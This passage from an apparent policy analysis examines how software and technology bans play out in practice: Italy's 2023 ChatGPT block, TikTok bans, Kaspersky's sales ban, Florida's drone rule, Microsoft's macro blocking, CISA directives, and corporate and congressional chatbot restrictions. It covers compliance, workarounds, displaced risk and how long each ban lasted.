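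ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, two days before the deadline (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI also gave some of the extra information it published to people outside Europe (ANSA, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, 2023), so the order affected people the authority had no power to protect. The authority ended its investigation in December 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because it found that the authority lacked jurisdiction. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm, *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order*, 2026).

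### What Italian programmers did in the first week

The block was sudden and covered one country, so economists could estimate its effect by comparing that country with others. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code with a public timestamp on every action. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, before and after the block. Anything that affected programmers in all three countries, such as a change to GitHub itself, should cancel out, leaving an estimate of the block's effect.

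Their abstract reports that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the block. Output is measured narrowly, as the chance that a programmer published a release (a finished version of a program that others can download) on a given day. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their average chance of publishing a release was 2.4% a day, and the block lowered it by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 fewer releases over two days, counting at most one per person per day.

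Nothing else in the main results changed clearly. Total activity on the site and two broader measures of coding output did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect, and the drop in releases had disappeared by the third working day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think the recovery came from people bypassing the block. OpenAI blocked visitors based on where they connected from, so people could get back in with a VPN, which routes traffic through a server in another country. On 3 April, the first working day after the block began, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were about 52 points above the expected level, on a scale where the busiest day counts as 100. The increase faded over the next three days, which could mean either that people had found a VPN or that they had given up.

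Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from by passing it through volunteers' computers. The number of Italians using Tor in the ordinary way hardly changed, but the number using bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the network, rose by about 9% over the week. They suggest that people chose bridges because they are harder for firewalls to recognise. But a bridge hides Tor from the user's employer or internet provider, not from the websites they visit, because traffic leaves the network in the same way with or without a bridge. Bridges might have helped someone in an office that blocks Tor, but they would not have made ChatGPT any more likely to accept the connection, so the rise in their use is weaker evidence of evasion than the VPN searches.

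### What later studies changed

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It no longer reports the 50% fall, and releases are no longer among its main measures. *Beyond Code*, by a separate team (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), covers all four weeks of the block and the month after it.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
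|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared Italy with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period during the block | Two working days, then three more | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes each week |
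| Overall result | Down by about half for two days, among users with an organisation | No significant change | Down 6.4% |

The 2024 paper did find that users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became slightly more active during the first week, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these less experienced programmers down. Bonabi and colleagues found instead that output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users. Both results could be true, because the 2024 paper mostly recorded whether people did anything on a given day, while the 2025 study counted how much they did in a week. Without ChatGPT, someone might work on more days but finish less.

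The 6.4% fall is better evidence about the block than the 50% one, since it comes from more people over a longer time. It also suggests that many programmers did not just turn on a VPN and carry on as before. But the fall was uneven. Compared with the last week before the block, output was about 8% lower in the first week, close to normal in the second and third, and about 7% lower in the fourth. The fourth week included a public holiday on Tuesday 25 April, when many Italians also take the Monday off. The study adjusts for the holiday but not for the Monday.

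The fall in output doesn't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT, because that number depends on how much a user's output drops without it. Suppose half of Italian programmers used ChatGPT. If losing it cut a user's output by 20%, a 6.4% overall fall would mean that 64% of users had stopped. If losing it cut a user's output by 30%, the same fall would mean that only 43% had.

The two teams also disagree about whether people had alternatives. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, were available during the block. Bonabi and colleagues found that Bard reached the EU in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024, both after the block, so they appear to be right on this point. However, they leave out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and already had users that spring. They also tested whether people had moved to GitHub Copilot,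 a paid code-completion tool, by comparing projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that few people had switched.

The paper's check on VPNs is less convincing. Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis for the first week alone, assuming few people would have had a VPN by then, and got similar results. But VPN searches peaked on the first working day, so that week is a poor approximation of a period without VPN use. If some Italians used VPNs throughout the ban, the true effect of losing ChatGPT was larger than 6.4%.

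### TikTok in Nepal, India and the United States

Nepal banned TikTok on 13 November 2023, mainly on the grounds that it disrupted social harmony, and lifted the ban in August 2024. *Regulating Social Media* (Khatiwada, Ciuba and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 108 regular users soon afterwards. It reports that 36% stopped when the ban came in, 14% had already stopped, 12% continued, and 23% returned once it was over. These percentages fit a total of 132 answers rather than 108, so some people apparently gave more than one. Forty-eight people said they had stopped because of the ban, about three times as many as the 15 who described how they had kept using TikTok.

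The workarounds were simple. Six people used a VPN, and another six changed their device's DNS setting, which tells it where to look up website addresses. The remaining three installed the app from outside the app store or used TikTok's website. Changing a DNS setting is free and takes a minute or two, so a block that can be bypassed this way mostly stops people who don't know how or don't care enough. Everyone who got round the ban lived in a city, had reliable Wi-Fi at home and held a degree.

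The researchers recruited a small sample through colleges, social media and word of mouth. People who had left TikTok for good were less likely to take part in a survey of regular users, which would make the ban look less effective than it was. Some of those who broke the ban may not have admitted it, and that would bias the results the other way.

India's ban lasted much longer. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, the government blocked 59 Chinese apps on security grounds, including TikTok, which had around 200 million users there. TikTok withdrew its service, so people could not regain access just by changing a setting. Instagram launched its own short-video feature in India within about ten days, and YouTube began testing one there that September. These launches show that rivals expected people to look for a substitute, but not how many found one.

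The US gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for carrying the app, but users would face no penalty. In the days before the deadline, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined RedNote, another Chinese app, some of them openly joking about the law's purpose. TikTok shut down its US service on the evening of 18 January. Many people could not get back in with a VPN, apparently because the app also checked where they had registered their account or SIM card.

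TikTok came back the next day, after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google waited for further assurances before allowing new downloads again in mid-February, but anyone who already had the app could use it. Trump postponed enforcement several times. The dispute ended in January 2026, when a joint venture led by American investors took over the US business and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The company itself had turned the app off, and existing American users were without it for less than a day.

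### Kaspersky's customers after the 2024 sales ban

The US ban on selling Kaspersky software, which the Commerce Department announced in June 2024, also worked through the vendor. Kaspersky could sign no new US customers from 20 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Growing Technology Supply Chain Risks*. It could keep sending updates to existing customers and running the cloud service that supports its antivirus program until 29 September. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the ban, allowed this time for customers to find alternatives. People and businesses that kept using the program after that date broke no law, but bureau officials warned that they did so at their own risk.

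Bitsight's *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban* found that, almost three months after the ban's cut-off date, more than 40% of the US organisations Bitsight had seen using Kaspersky before the announcement still appeared to be using it. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Organizations Still Using Kaspersky Products Despite Ban* reported that these included 19 government entities.

Bitsight detected this use by looking for traffic between an organisation's internet addresses and Kaspersky's update servers. Such traffic shows that a copy of the program was still installed and trying to connect, even if it no longer received anything. The method counts an organisation with one forgotten laptop the same as one with 5,000 computers, so the number of machines running Kaspersky may have fallen by much more than the number of organisations. The evidence is stronger for the just under 60% of organisations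 that had stopped, because Bitsight had seen their traffic before and could no longer find it. They had changed supplier, or at least removed the program, though they had no legal duty to do so.

Three months may not be enough for a large company to end its contracts and test a replacement. According to Bitsight's earlier count, nearly a quarter of the 1,000 largest US companies appeared to use Kaspersky when the government announced the ban, so the 40% might have kept falling in 2025.

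### Personal devices

Compliance with an employer's ban is hardest to measure on staff's own phones and laptops. Inspectors found in 2023 that the US tax agency had not told staff who used their own devices for work that the TikTok ban applied to them, and the agency planned to update that policy by October 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Republicans press IRS on noncompliance with federal TikTok ban*.

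The Italian studies contain one hint that work devices differ from private ones. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their own equipment, so employees would have had to get round the block at home or on a personal device. This might explain why releases fell more among programmers who listed an organisation (an estimated 1.2 points) than among other programmers (0.3 points). But each estimate has a standard error (the usual margin of uncertainty) of 0.5, and the gap of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be chance.

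The best figures for personal use are self-reported. Danish employees whose employers prohibited chatbots were about a third as likely to use them as similar workers elsewhere, and about a quarter of the Nepali users who faced a choice kept using the banned software. The two surveys differ too much in country, product and kind of ban to support a firm rule, but both suggest that most people stop and a substantial minority do not.

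The most complete removal from personal devices happened without users choosing it. In September 2024, shortly before it had to stop providing updates, Kaspersky replaced its antivirus program on many American customers' Windows computers with UltraAV, a product from a US company that had agreed to take over its customers. This ended these customers' use of Kaspersky almost completely and nearly overnight. Kaspersky had emailed people about the change, but many learned of it only when an unfamiliar program appeared, and some took it for a virus. Kaspersky could install a program of its choice on customers' computers without asking them, which was the kind of access DHS had worried about in 2017.

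## Whether security improves or the risk moves

A ban that most people obey can still leave an institution no safer. The replacement software and any hidden use of the banned software have their own risks, and attackers can change their methods once many of their targets have switched.

### Adding up the remaining risk

Suppose each user of a product carries one unit of risk before a ban. Afterwards a share s of them switch to a substitute with relative risk q, so a q of 0.4 means the substitute is 40% as risky as the banned product. A share h carry on in secret with relative risk m, which is above 1 if hiding makes their use more dangerous. The rest stop and add nothing. The remaining risk, as a fraction of the original, is

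s × q + h × m

and the ban helps if this is below 1. The two cases below are illustrative. Both assume the same substitute (q = 0.4) and the same danger from hidden use (m = 1.5).

| Invented case | Switch (s) | Hide (h) | Stop | Risk from switchers | Risk from hidden use | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users switch | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Most users hide | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 1.02 |

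The ban removes 42% of the risk when most users switch, although the fifth of users who hide their use account for more than half of the remaining risk. If most users hide their use instead, the ban slightly increases the risk.

If a tenth of users stop, as in both cases, and hidden use is one and a half times as risky, the ban leaves total risk unchanged when about 58% of users continue in secret. If hidden use is three times as risky, that share falls to about 25%. In the Danish chatbot survey, use under an employer's ban was about a third of the usual rate. At that rate, a ban would reduce risk under the first assumption and increase it under the second.

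The formula treats q as fixed, but attackers may start to target a substitute once enough people use it. It also puts every kind of harm on one scale and counts people who stop as a pure gain, without accounting for anything they can no longer do.

### Florida's drones

A 2021 Florida law required a state department to approve drone manufacturers and gave public bodies until 1 January 2023 to stop flying all other drones. The first list named five companies, none of them Chinese. Officer.com's *Compromised Air Space* reported that a new rule in April 2023 replaced the list with security requirements and a ban on drones from any "foreign country of concern". The Chinese company DJI holds about 80% of the US drone market, according to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural extension service, so the rule grounded many of the drones that the state's police and fire departments flew.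 Officials feared that the drones could send video and data to China.

The replacement drones did badly. Orlando police sergeant David Cruz told a state Senate hearing in March 2023 that his force had had five failures with approved drones in a year and a half and none with DJI, the Miami Herald reported. In Palm Beach County, a spare battery caught fire on the floor of a pilot's vehicle while he drove home, according to Local 10 (2023), a Miami television station. Collier County's approved drones could not fly at night.

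These witnesses wanted their old drones back, and none of them said how many flights their forces had made, so the five failures can't be converted into a rate per flight. But Cruz's comparison is hard to explain by chance. His force had flown DJI drones for five years, and would have seen about 17 failures in that time if they had failed as often as the approved drones. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site openly hostile to the ban, attributes the count of five to Palm Beach County as well, apparently by mistake.

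Whether the substitutes were riskier depends on the type of harm. A drone that falls out of the sky is more dangerous to the people below, so q was above 1 for accidents. For spying by China, q may have been close to zero. Combining the two into one figure would require deciding how harmful leaked video is compared with an accident.

The size of the original spying risk is also unknown. A University of South Florida team was due to finish analysing confiscated drones by the summer of 2024, but DroneXL could find no published results in November 2025. DroneXL takes this as proof that the team found nothing, but the team may equally have stalled or reported in private. DroneXL also cites a 2020 audit by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which found no evidence of DJI drones sending data to China.

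By then Florida was handing more than 500 of the drones to US Special Operations Command for training, and technicians were reprogramming them so they could not contact outside networks. DroneXL argues that police could have managed the risk similarly, and an Orange County lieutenant had told senators that his force kept its drones' data off the internet. That is a fair point against a total ban, though reprogramming 500 drones in one warehouse is easier than making sure hundreds of departments keep theirs offline.

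Many departments flew less. Palm Beach County went from more than 100 drone missions a month to five. Under the formula, those lost flights would count as reduced risk, but the county had often used them to look for missing children and people with Alzheimer's disease. Cost was part of the problem. The state set aside $25 million for replacements, and Seminole County's fire department paid $10,000 to $15,000 for each new drone, against about $2,500 for a DJI equivalent. Broward County's sheriff grounded 63 drones and replaced them with three.

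The best-known cost figure, $200 million for all the Chinese drones that Florida's public bodies owned, comes from Tom Wright, a state senator who sponsored the 2021 law and later opposed the ban. It looks much too high. Broward's 63 drones were worth about $300,000, or less than $5,000 each. At that price, $200 million would buy about 42,000 drones.

### What attackers did after Microsoft blocked macros

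Attackers also look for substitutes when they lose a tool. For years criminals had emailed Office documents containing macros, which are small embedded programs, and persuaded people to switch them on. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable an old type of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would block the more common type in files from the internet. It rolled out the changes during 2022 and briefly reversed one in July, as Wixey recounts in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* for the security firm Sophos. This was far milder than a ban because people could keep using Office, but it had much the same effect on attackers.

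Attackers adapted within months. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint, found that the use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using container files (such as archives and disk images) or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%, from a very low starting point, and at least ten of the groups Proofpoint tracks had started using them since February 2022.

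The containers got around Microsoft's block because it relied on a hidden label that Windows puts on files from the internet. Office refuses to run macros in a labelled document. When a criminal put the document inside a disk image, Windows labelled the disk image but not the document. A container could also carry a shortcut or a program that installed malware without any macro.

It is harder to say whether attacks fell overall. Container campaigns rose by about 130, from about 70 in October 2021 to close to 200 the following June, Computer Weekly reported. A two-thirds fall in macro campaigns would outweigh that increase only if there had been more than about 200 of them at the start. Campaign counts also leave out how many people opened the files, and an unfamiliar disk image may fool fewer people than a Word document. Proofpoint sells protection against these emails, so it has some interest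 in describing a threat that keeps changing. It also warned that a single large group could shift its numbers, as the gang behind the Emotet malware did in March 2022.

Microsoft's change may well have reduced harm, but by less than the 66% fall suggests. Much of that fall came before Microsoft had finished rolling out the block, so attackers were reacting partly to the announcement. An institution that announces a ban months ahead gives both its staff and attackers time to prepare.

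### Remote-access devices in insurers' claims

Insurers have some of the best data on where attackers go next, because their customers report break-ins to get paid. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) covers claims by the US businesses it insures. None of the ransomware attacks behind the 2025 claims began with an email. At-Bay attributes this to better email filters and to attackers moving to easier targets, above all VPN devices. VPNs accounted for 38% of ransomware attacks with a known entry point in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

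The last two columns are calculated from these shares and At-Bay's index of how often its customers suffered ransomware, on which 2021 equals 100. The calculation assumes that attacks with an unknown entry point divide in the same way as the rest.

| Year | Ransomware index | Share through VPNs | Attacks through VPNs | Attacks by other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 83 | 38% | 32 | 51 |
| 2024 | 97 | 66% | 64 | 33 |
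| 2025 | 99 | 73% | 72 | 27 |

Attacks by other routes nearly halved, attacks through VPNs more than doubled, and the total rose by about a fifth. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but it could also be a coincidence. Attacks on VPNs might have grown anyway, and ransomware might have been even worse without better email filters.

The same insurer's data can be used to estimate the effect of switching VPN brands, as many Ivanti gateway customers did after 2024. Between January 2024 and March 2025, businesses with Cisco or Citrix VPNs were 6.8 times as likely to suffer ransomware as businesses with no VPN that At-Bay could detect. Businesses with other on-premises VPNs were 3.7 times as likely. If the two figures share a baseline and the devices caused the difference, switching from Cisco to another on-premises brand would have given a company a q of about 0.54. Switching from an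 on-premises device to a cloud-based service would have given a q of roughly 0.25.

Attackers then switched brands too. In July 2025 a ransomware group called Akira began targeting SonicWall devices, and SonicWall featured in 55% of that year's ransomware claims that began with remote access. Some of that share may reflect how many customers SonicWall has. But 86% of Akira's victims had a SonicWall device, and its attacks often finished within hours, which persuaded At-Bay that the group was choosing victims by brand. A company that had left Cisco for SonicWall because of the 2024 figures would have switched shortly before these attacks. At-Bay concluded that the underlying weaknesses "are not distinct to the SonicWall devices", and advises companies to stop using on-premise VPNs of any brand.

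At-Bay has a stake in this advice because it sells round-the-clock monitoring as well as insurance, and it emphasises in its report that none of its monitoring customers filed an Akira claim. But an insurer loses money when it misjudges which products are dangerous, so it also has good reason to count carefully. A second insurer, Coalition, found a similar pattern. VPNs were the entry point in 59% of its ransomware cases where investigators confirmed the technology, and SonicWall was again the most frequent target, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*.

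Company size is a bigger problem for the multiples of 3.7 and 6.8. Coalition's customers with more than $100 million in revenue were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those with less than $25 million. Large firms are probably also more likely to run their own VPN devices, so some of the risk At-Bay measured may come from company size. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools* reported that At-Bay adjusted for how common each product was, but that would not remove the effect of size. The true q for a move to the cloud is therefore probably higher than 0.25, though it could still be well below 1.

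### Orders to repair known flaws

The most encouraging figures come from orders that made agencies fix flaws instead of removing products. In November 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01 and a public catalogue of flaws. The catalogue lists a flaw only if it has a standard identifier, there is good evidence that attackers have used it, and a fix or workaround exists. Civilian agencies must meet a deadline for each entry, usually between one and three weeks.

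CISA published results in 2023, when the catalogue passed 1,000 entries. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that the share of listed flaws that agencies left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. Agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The Record reported that Goldstein, a senior CISA official, also told Congress that agencies' exposure to listed flaws on internet-facing systems had fallen by 79% in a year, even though the catalogue had grown.

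CISA was evaluating its own directive, but it also published a rough comparison. State and local governments and infrastructure operators that used its free scanning service, and that the directive did not bind, cut their long-open flaws by 31%, compared with 72% for federal agencies. The gap may understate the combined effect of the catalogue and the order, because the comparison group had volunteered for scanning and could read the same catalogue. It could also overstate the effect of the order, because federal agencies had more staff and money to fix flaws.

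In an outside check, Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations. Its report, *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), found that federal agencies bound by the directive were 63% more likely than others to fix a listed flaw on time. Organisations in general met the deadline for only 40% of these flaws. These figures imply that agencies met it about 65% of the time, so roughly a third of their repairs were late. The directive required agencies to report their progress but, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, did not penalise those that missed the deadline. Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue, mostly those on servers, so the study covers little of the software on people's laptops.

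Edwards also found that organisations took 175 days to fix half of the listed flaws and 621 days to fix half of the others. That gap is weaker evidence for the directive, because most of these organisations were free to ignore it and because flaws under attack tend to be severe, so people would hurry to fix them anyway.

More recent data is worse. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), an analysis of why companies leave known flaws in place, cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Organisations fully fixed 38% of the catalogue's flaws in 2024 but only 26% in 2025, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Over the same period, the number of instances to fix rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. If the percentages apply to those instances, teams fixed about 137 million in 2025, up from about 112 million, but still fell further behind. The directive presumably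 didn't cover most of these organisations, so the decline doesn't show that federal agencies slipped too, but the agencies face the same growth in work.

### The 2026 directives

CISA responded on 10 June 2026 by replacing BOD 22-01 and an older directive with BOD 26-04, which no longer treats every listed flaw alike. CISA (2026) described the new directive as speeding up repairs of high-risk flaws "while deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities". Agencies must consider whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. When all the answers point to the highest risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must look for signs that an intruder has already used it. The least dangerous flaws can wait, in some cases until a system's next major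 upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

The search for intruders addresses a gap in the old deadlines, because patching a device does not remove an intruder who is already inside, as CISA had learned with Ivanti. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timetable "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that it gives no guidance for flaws that have no patch. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt it, so there are no results yet.

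Deferring repairs is risky if attackers turn to the flaws that agencies have put off. Sistany argues that organisations fix the easiest flaws first, so the ones left are harder to fix, often mistakes in a system's basic design, and that attackers tend to value these most. BOD 26-04 reduces this problem because it ranks flaws by danger instead of ease of repair. But the ranking depends partly on what attackers are doing now, and the macro and VPN cases suggest that this can change in less than a year.

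Another directive, BOD 26-02 from February 2026, names no vendor. It orders the removal of firewalls, routers, VPN gateways and similar network-edge devices whose makers have stopped issuing security updates. New flaws in these devices are never patched. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and Britain's NCSC, warns that hackers working for foreign states use them to get into newer systems. It also urges organisations not bound by the directive to follow it.

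Agencies had to immediately update any device that could still run supported software, and report the rest to CISA by 5 May. They have a year to replace the unsupported devices and two years to set up a process for tracking when support will end, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

This design avoids some of the difficulties of banning a brand. The order applies equally to every manufacturer, and replacement devices must still receive updates, which should keep q below 1. How far below is uncertain, since intruders broke into a fully updated Ivanti device as recently as October 2026. Hidden use is also unlikely, because employees have no reason to bring an old firewall back into the office.

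### Why direct evidence is rare

These figures measure how quickly agencies repaired flaws, which files criminals attached to emails, or which customers made an insurance claim, not how many break-ins an order prevented. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of research on why organisations do or don't install updates, says that CISA's orders must have affected organisations but that there is "little data available to investigate this".

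A large part of the reason is the lack of a control group. CISA's directives bind all civilian agencies on the same day, so there is no similar agency to compare them with. Private companies and state governments differ from federal agencies in size, budget and attackers.

Victims also keep incidents quiet. Policyholders may not tell even their insurers everything, because they worry about exposing commercial secrets, harming their reputation or inviting lawsuits, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body. Governments classify many of their own incidents, and a careful intruder may never be noticed.

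Institutions also usually make several changes at once. While the 2021 directive was in force, agencies were getting a dashboard of their unfixed flaws and new rules for the software they bought. Florida changed its drones, suppliers and budgets in the same few months. Even if break-ins or accidents had fallen, nobody could have said which change caused the drop.

Serious break-ins are also too rare in a small group of agencies to show quickly whether an order worked. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 102 agencies has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year, which gives about five in total. An order that halved the risk would lower the expected number to two or three. The count often changes that much from year to year by chance, so it would take several years to detect even an effect that large.

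The directive on unsupported devices offers a better opportunity than most to test whether security improves. Agencies will finish replacing their equipment at different times during the year, so CISA could compare break-ins at those that finished early with break-ins at those still waiting. The early finishers will probably be the better-run agencies, which would make replacement look more effective than it is, but CISA could use the inventories it holds to adjust for some of that.

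## How fast institutions act, how widely and for how long

Most software bans have dates, so we can compare how quickly institutions acted, how many people the bans covered and when institutions let the software back. Nobody can yet say how many break-ins a ban prevents. The comparison should also include an electronics company, a legislature and a city school system, because each restricted software and later reversed at least some of its restrictions.

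### Samsung's "temporary" restriction

Jo (2023) reports in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* that three engineers in Samsung's chip division gave source code and other confidential material to ChatGPT in spring 2023.

Samsung restricted generative AI about a month after the leak, but the notice that reached the press went to a different division from the one that had the leak. The company announced the restriction to staff at Device eXperience (DX), which makes phones and home appliances, on Friday 28 April (Kim, 2023, *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*). Gordon (2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*) describes a memo sent on Monday 1 May, so there may have been two notices. The chip division may also have had its own rules by then.

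Samsung's DX staff could not use ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work. They could use the chatbots outside work if they typed in nothing about their jobs. Samsung warned that anyone who misused the tools could be fired. Fortune (2023) lists Amazon, JPMorgan and Bank of America among the other companies that had warned staff about ChatGPT or reportedly banned it by that spring.

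Samsung called the restriction temporary. Kim's article in KED Global quotes the company as saying that it was reviewing security measures and would restrict the tools "until these measures are prepared". This put a condition for lifting the restriction in writing, but the condition was vague and only Samsung could meet it.

The restriction on DX lasted just over three years. On 12 June 2026, after a trial with about 2,500 employees, the division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its staff (Kim, 2026, *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*). The chip division was already using Claude and got ChatGPT on the same day, with Gemini due later in the year (TechBriefly, 2026). So the chip division, which had leaked the code, seems to have had an outside chatbot before DX, which received the ban.

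Nine days later OpenAI announced that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, and all DX employees worldwide, would get ChatGPT Enterprise and its coding tool Codex (OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026)). These are different products from the ones Samsung banned. In 2023 OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into the ordinary chatbot, while the enterprise edition comes with data protection and access controls. But employees still send Samsung's material to another company's servers, and Codex is of little use without access to code. In effect, Samsung now allows, under a contract, much of what it threatened to fire people for in 2023.

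The enterprise edition can't fully explain why Samsung adopted ChatGPT, because OpenAI began selling it in August 2023, four months after the ban, and Samsung waited almost three more years. By 2026 Samsung also had good commercial reasons to adopt ChatGPT. Its chairman wanted AI in every part of the business, and the company was working with OpenAI to supply memory chips for AI data centres. Outsiders can't tell how much these reasons mattered compared with the security measures Samsung said it was preparing.

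### What the US House allows its staff to use

The chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives manages the computers that members' staff use and decides which programs may run on them. In June 2023 the office allowed staff limited use of the paid version of ChatGPT and banned the free version, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

On Friday 29 March 2024, Catherine Szpindor, then chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives, banned Microsoft's Copilot. Her office removed and blocked it on all House Windows devices the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024). The House's cybersecurity office thought Copilot could expose data to cloud services that the House had not approved, but no leak had prompted the order. The ban covered the commercial version, while a government version was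 still under review, according to The Decoder's *US House of Representatives bans Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot for congressional staffers*.

Speaker Mike Johnson announced Copilot's return on 17 September 2025, almost eighteen months after the House banned it. The House had arranged up to 6,000 licences for a year, with "heightened legal and data protections" (Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025)). The new edition could connect to a user's email and stored files, so it may well have had access to more House data than the banned one. That makes sense if the House objected to where its data went, since a contract can control that however much the tool can read.

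More than security had changed. AI companies were offering their products to the government for $1, and Johnson's office was discussing that price for Copilot. FedScoop reported that Johnson also presented the rollout as evidence that the US could "win the AI race". People familiar with the House's operations later told reporters that the House had moved quickly partly to keep up with the executive branch.

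On 23 June 2025 the US House's chief administrative officer told staff to remove WhatsApp from House devices, including the browser version. CyberScoop's *Meta confused over WhatsApp ban issued to House staffers* reported that the ban would take effect the following week. The House cybersecurity office objected that WhatsApp was not open about how it protected user data and did not encrypt stored data. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, replied that its messages are end-to-end encrypted, unlike those in most of the apps the House had approved (Axios' *Scoop* (2025)).

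The two sides were partly talking about different things, because end-to-end encryption protects a message in transit between phones but does not determine how the app stores it afterwards. The office suggested five alternatives, including Signal and Apple's iMessage, which also encrypt messages end to end, so staff could switch easily. The office does not seem to have reversed the ban since.

The House has become much more permissive about chatbots. By August 2026 it allowed Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for official work, according to a Washington Post investigation carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). That June, after a trial, it had released an enterprise chatbot to all staff, according to the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The current rules govern how staff use the tools.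 Staff may not enter constituents' personal information, use AI to make deepfakes or personnel decisions, or let it finalise legislation.

A rule about what people type is much harder to enforce than a block on a program. Nobody the reporters asked knew of a staff member the House had disciplined for breaking the AI rules, and most of those interviewed did not know what the rules were. One Republican aide had loaded years of text messages and phone contacts into a personal Claude account. About half of the 6,000 Copilot licences were in use. Ending the Copilot ban gave staff an approved tool but did not stop them from using personal accounts, which supporters of approved tools hope to replace.

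### New York City's schools

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in early January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released it. The department worried that the chatbot would harm pupils' learning and that its answers might be unsafe or inaccurate. Schools that wanted to teach about AI could ask for access. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy in an essay for the education news site Chalkbeat, writing that the first reaction had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils.

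The ban lasted about four and a half months. In September 2026 the city banned generative AI again, this time for pupils in elementary and middle schools, according to Education Week.

These decisions were about learning, so they are evidence only of how long bans last, not of whether bans make computers safer. New York allowed ChatGPT again without a fix from OpenAI or a special edition, and reinstated part of the ban three years later.

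### The cases side by side

The table counts days from the event that led to each order, where that event had a single date, and gives each case's status as of early December 2026. Alongside newer cases, it includes New York's Zoom ban, Italy's limit on ChatGPT, China's notices about OpenClaw and the three cases from federal agencies.

| Case | Trigger | Days to the order | Deadline | Scope | Duration or current state | What ended it |
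|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, US government, 2017 | Doubt about Russian control | No single start date | 90 days to start removal | Civilian agencies, then the whole federal government | In force after nine years | Nothing |
| Zoom, New York City schools, 2020 | Security flaws and disrupted lessons | About 8 | As soon as possible | City schools | About a month | A version with stricter settings |
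| ChatGPT, New York City schools, 2023 | Worry about learning | About 35 from its release | Immediate | School devices and networks | About 4.5 months; partial ban since September 2026 | The chancellor changed the policy |
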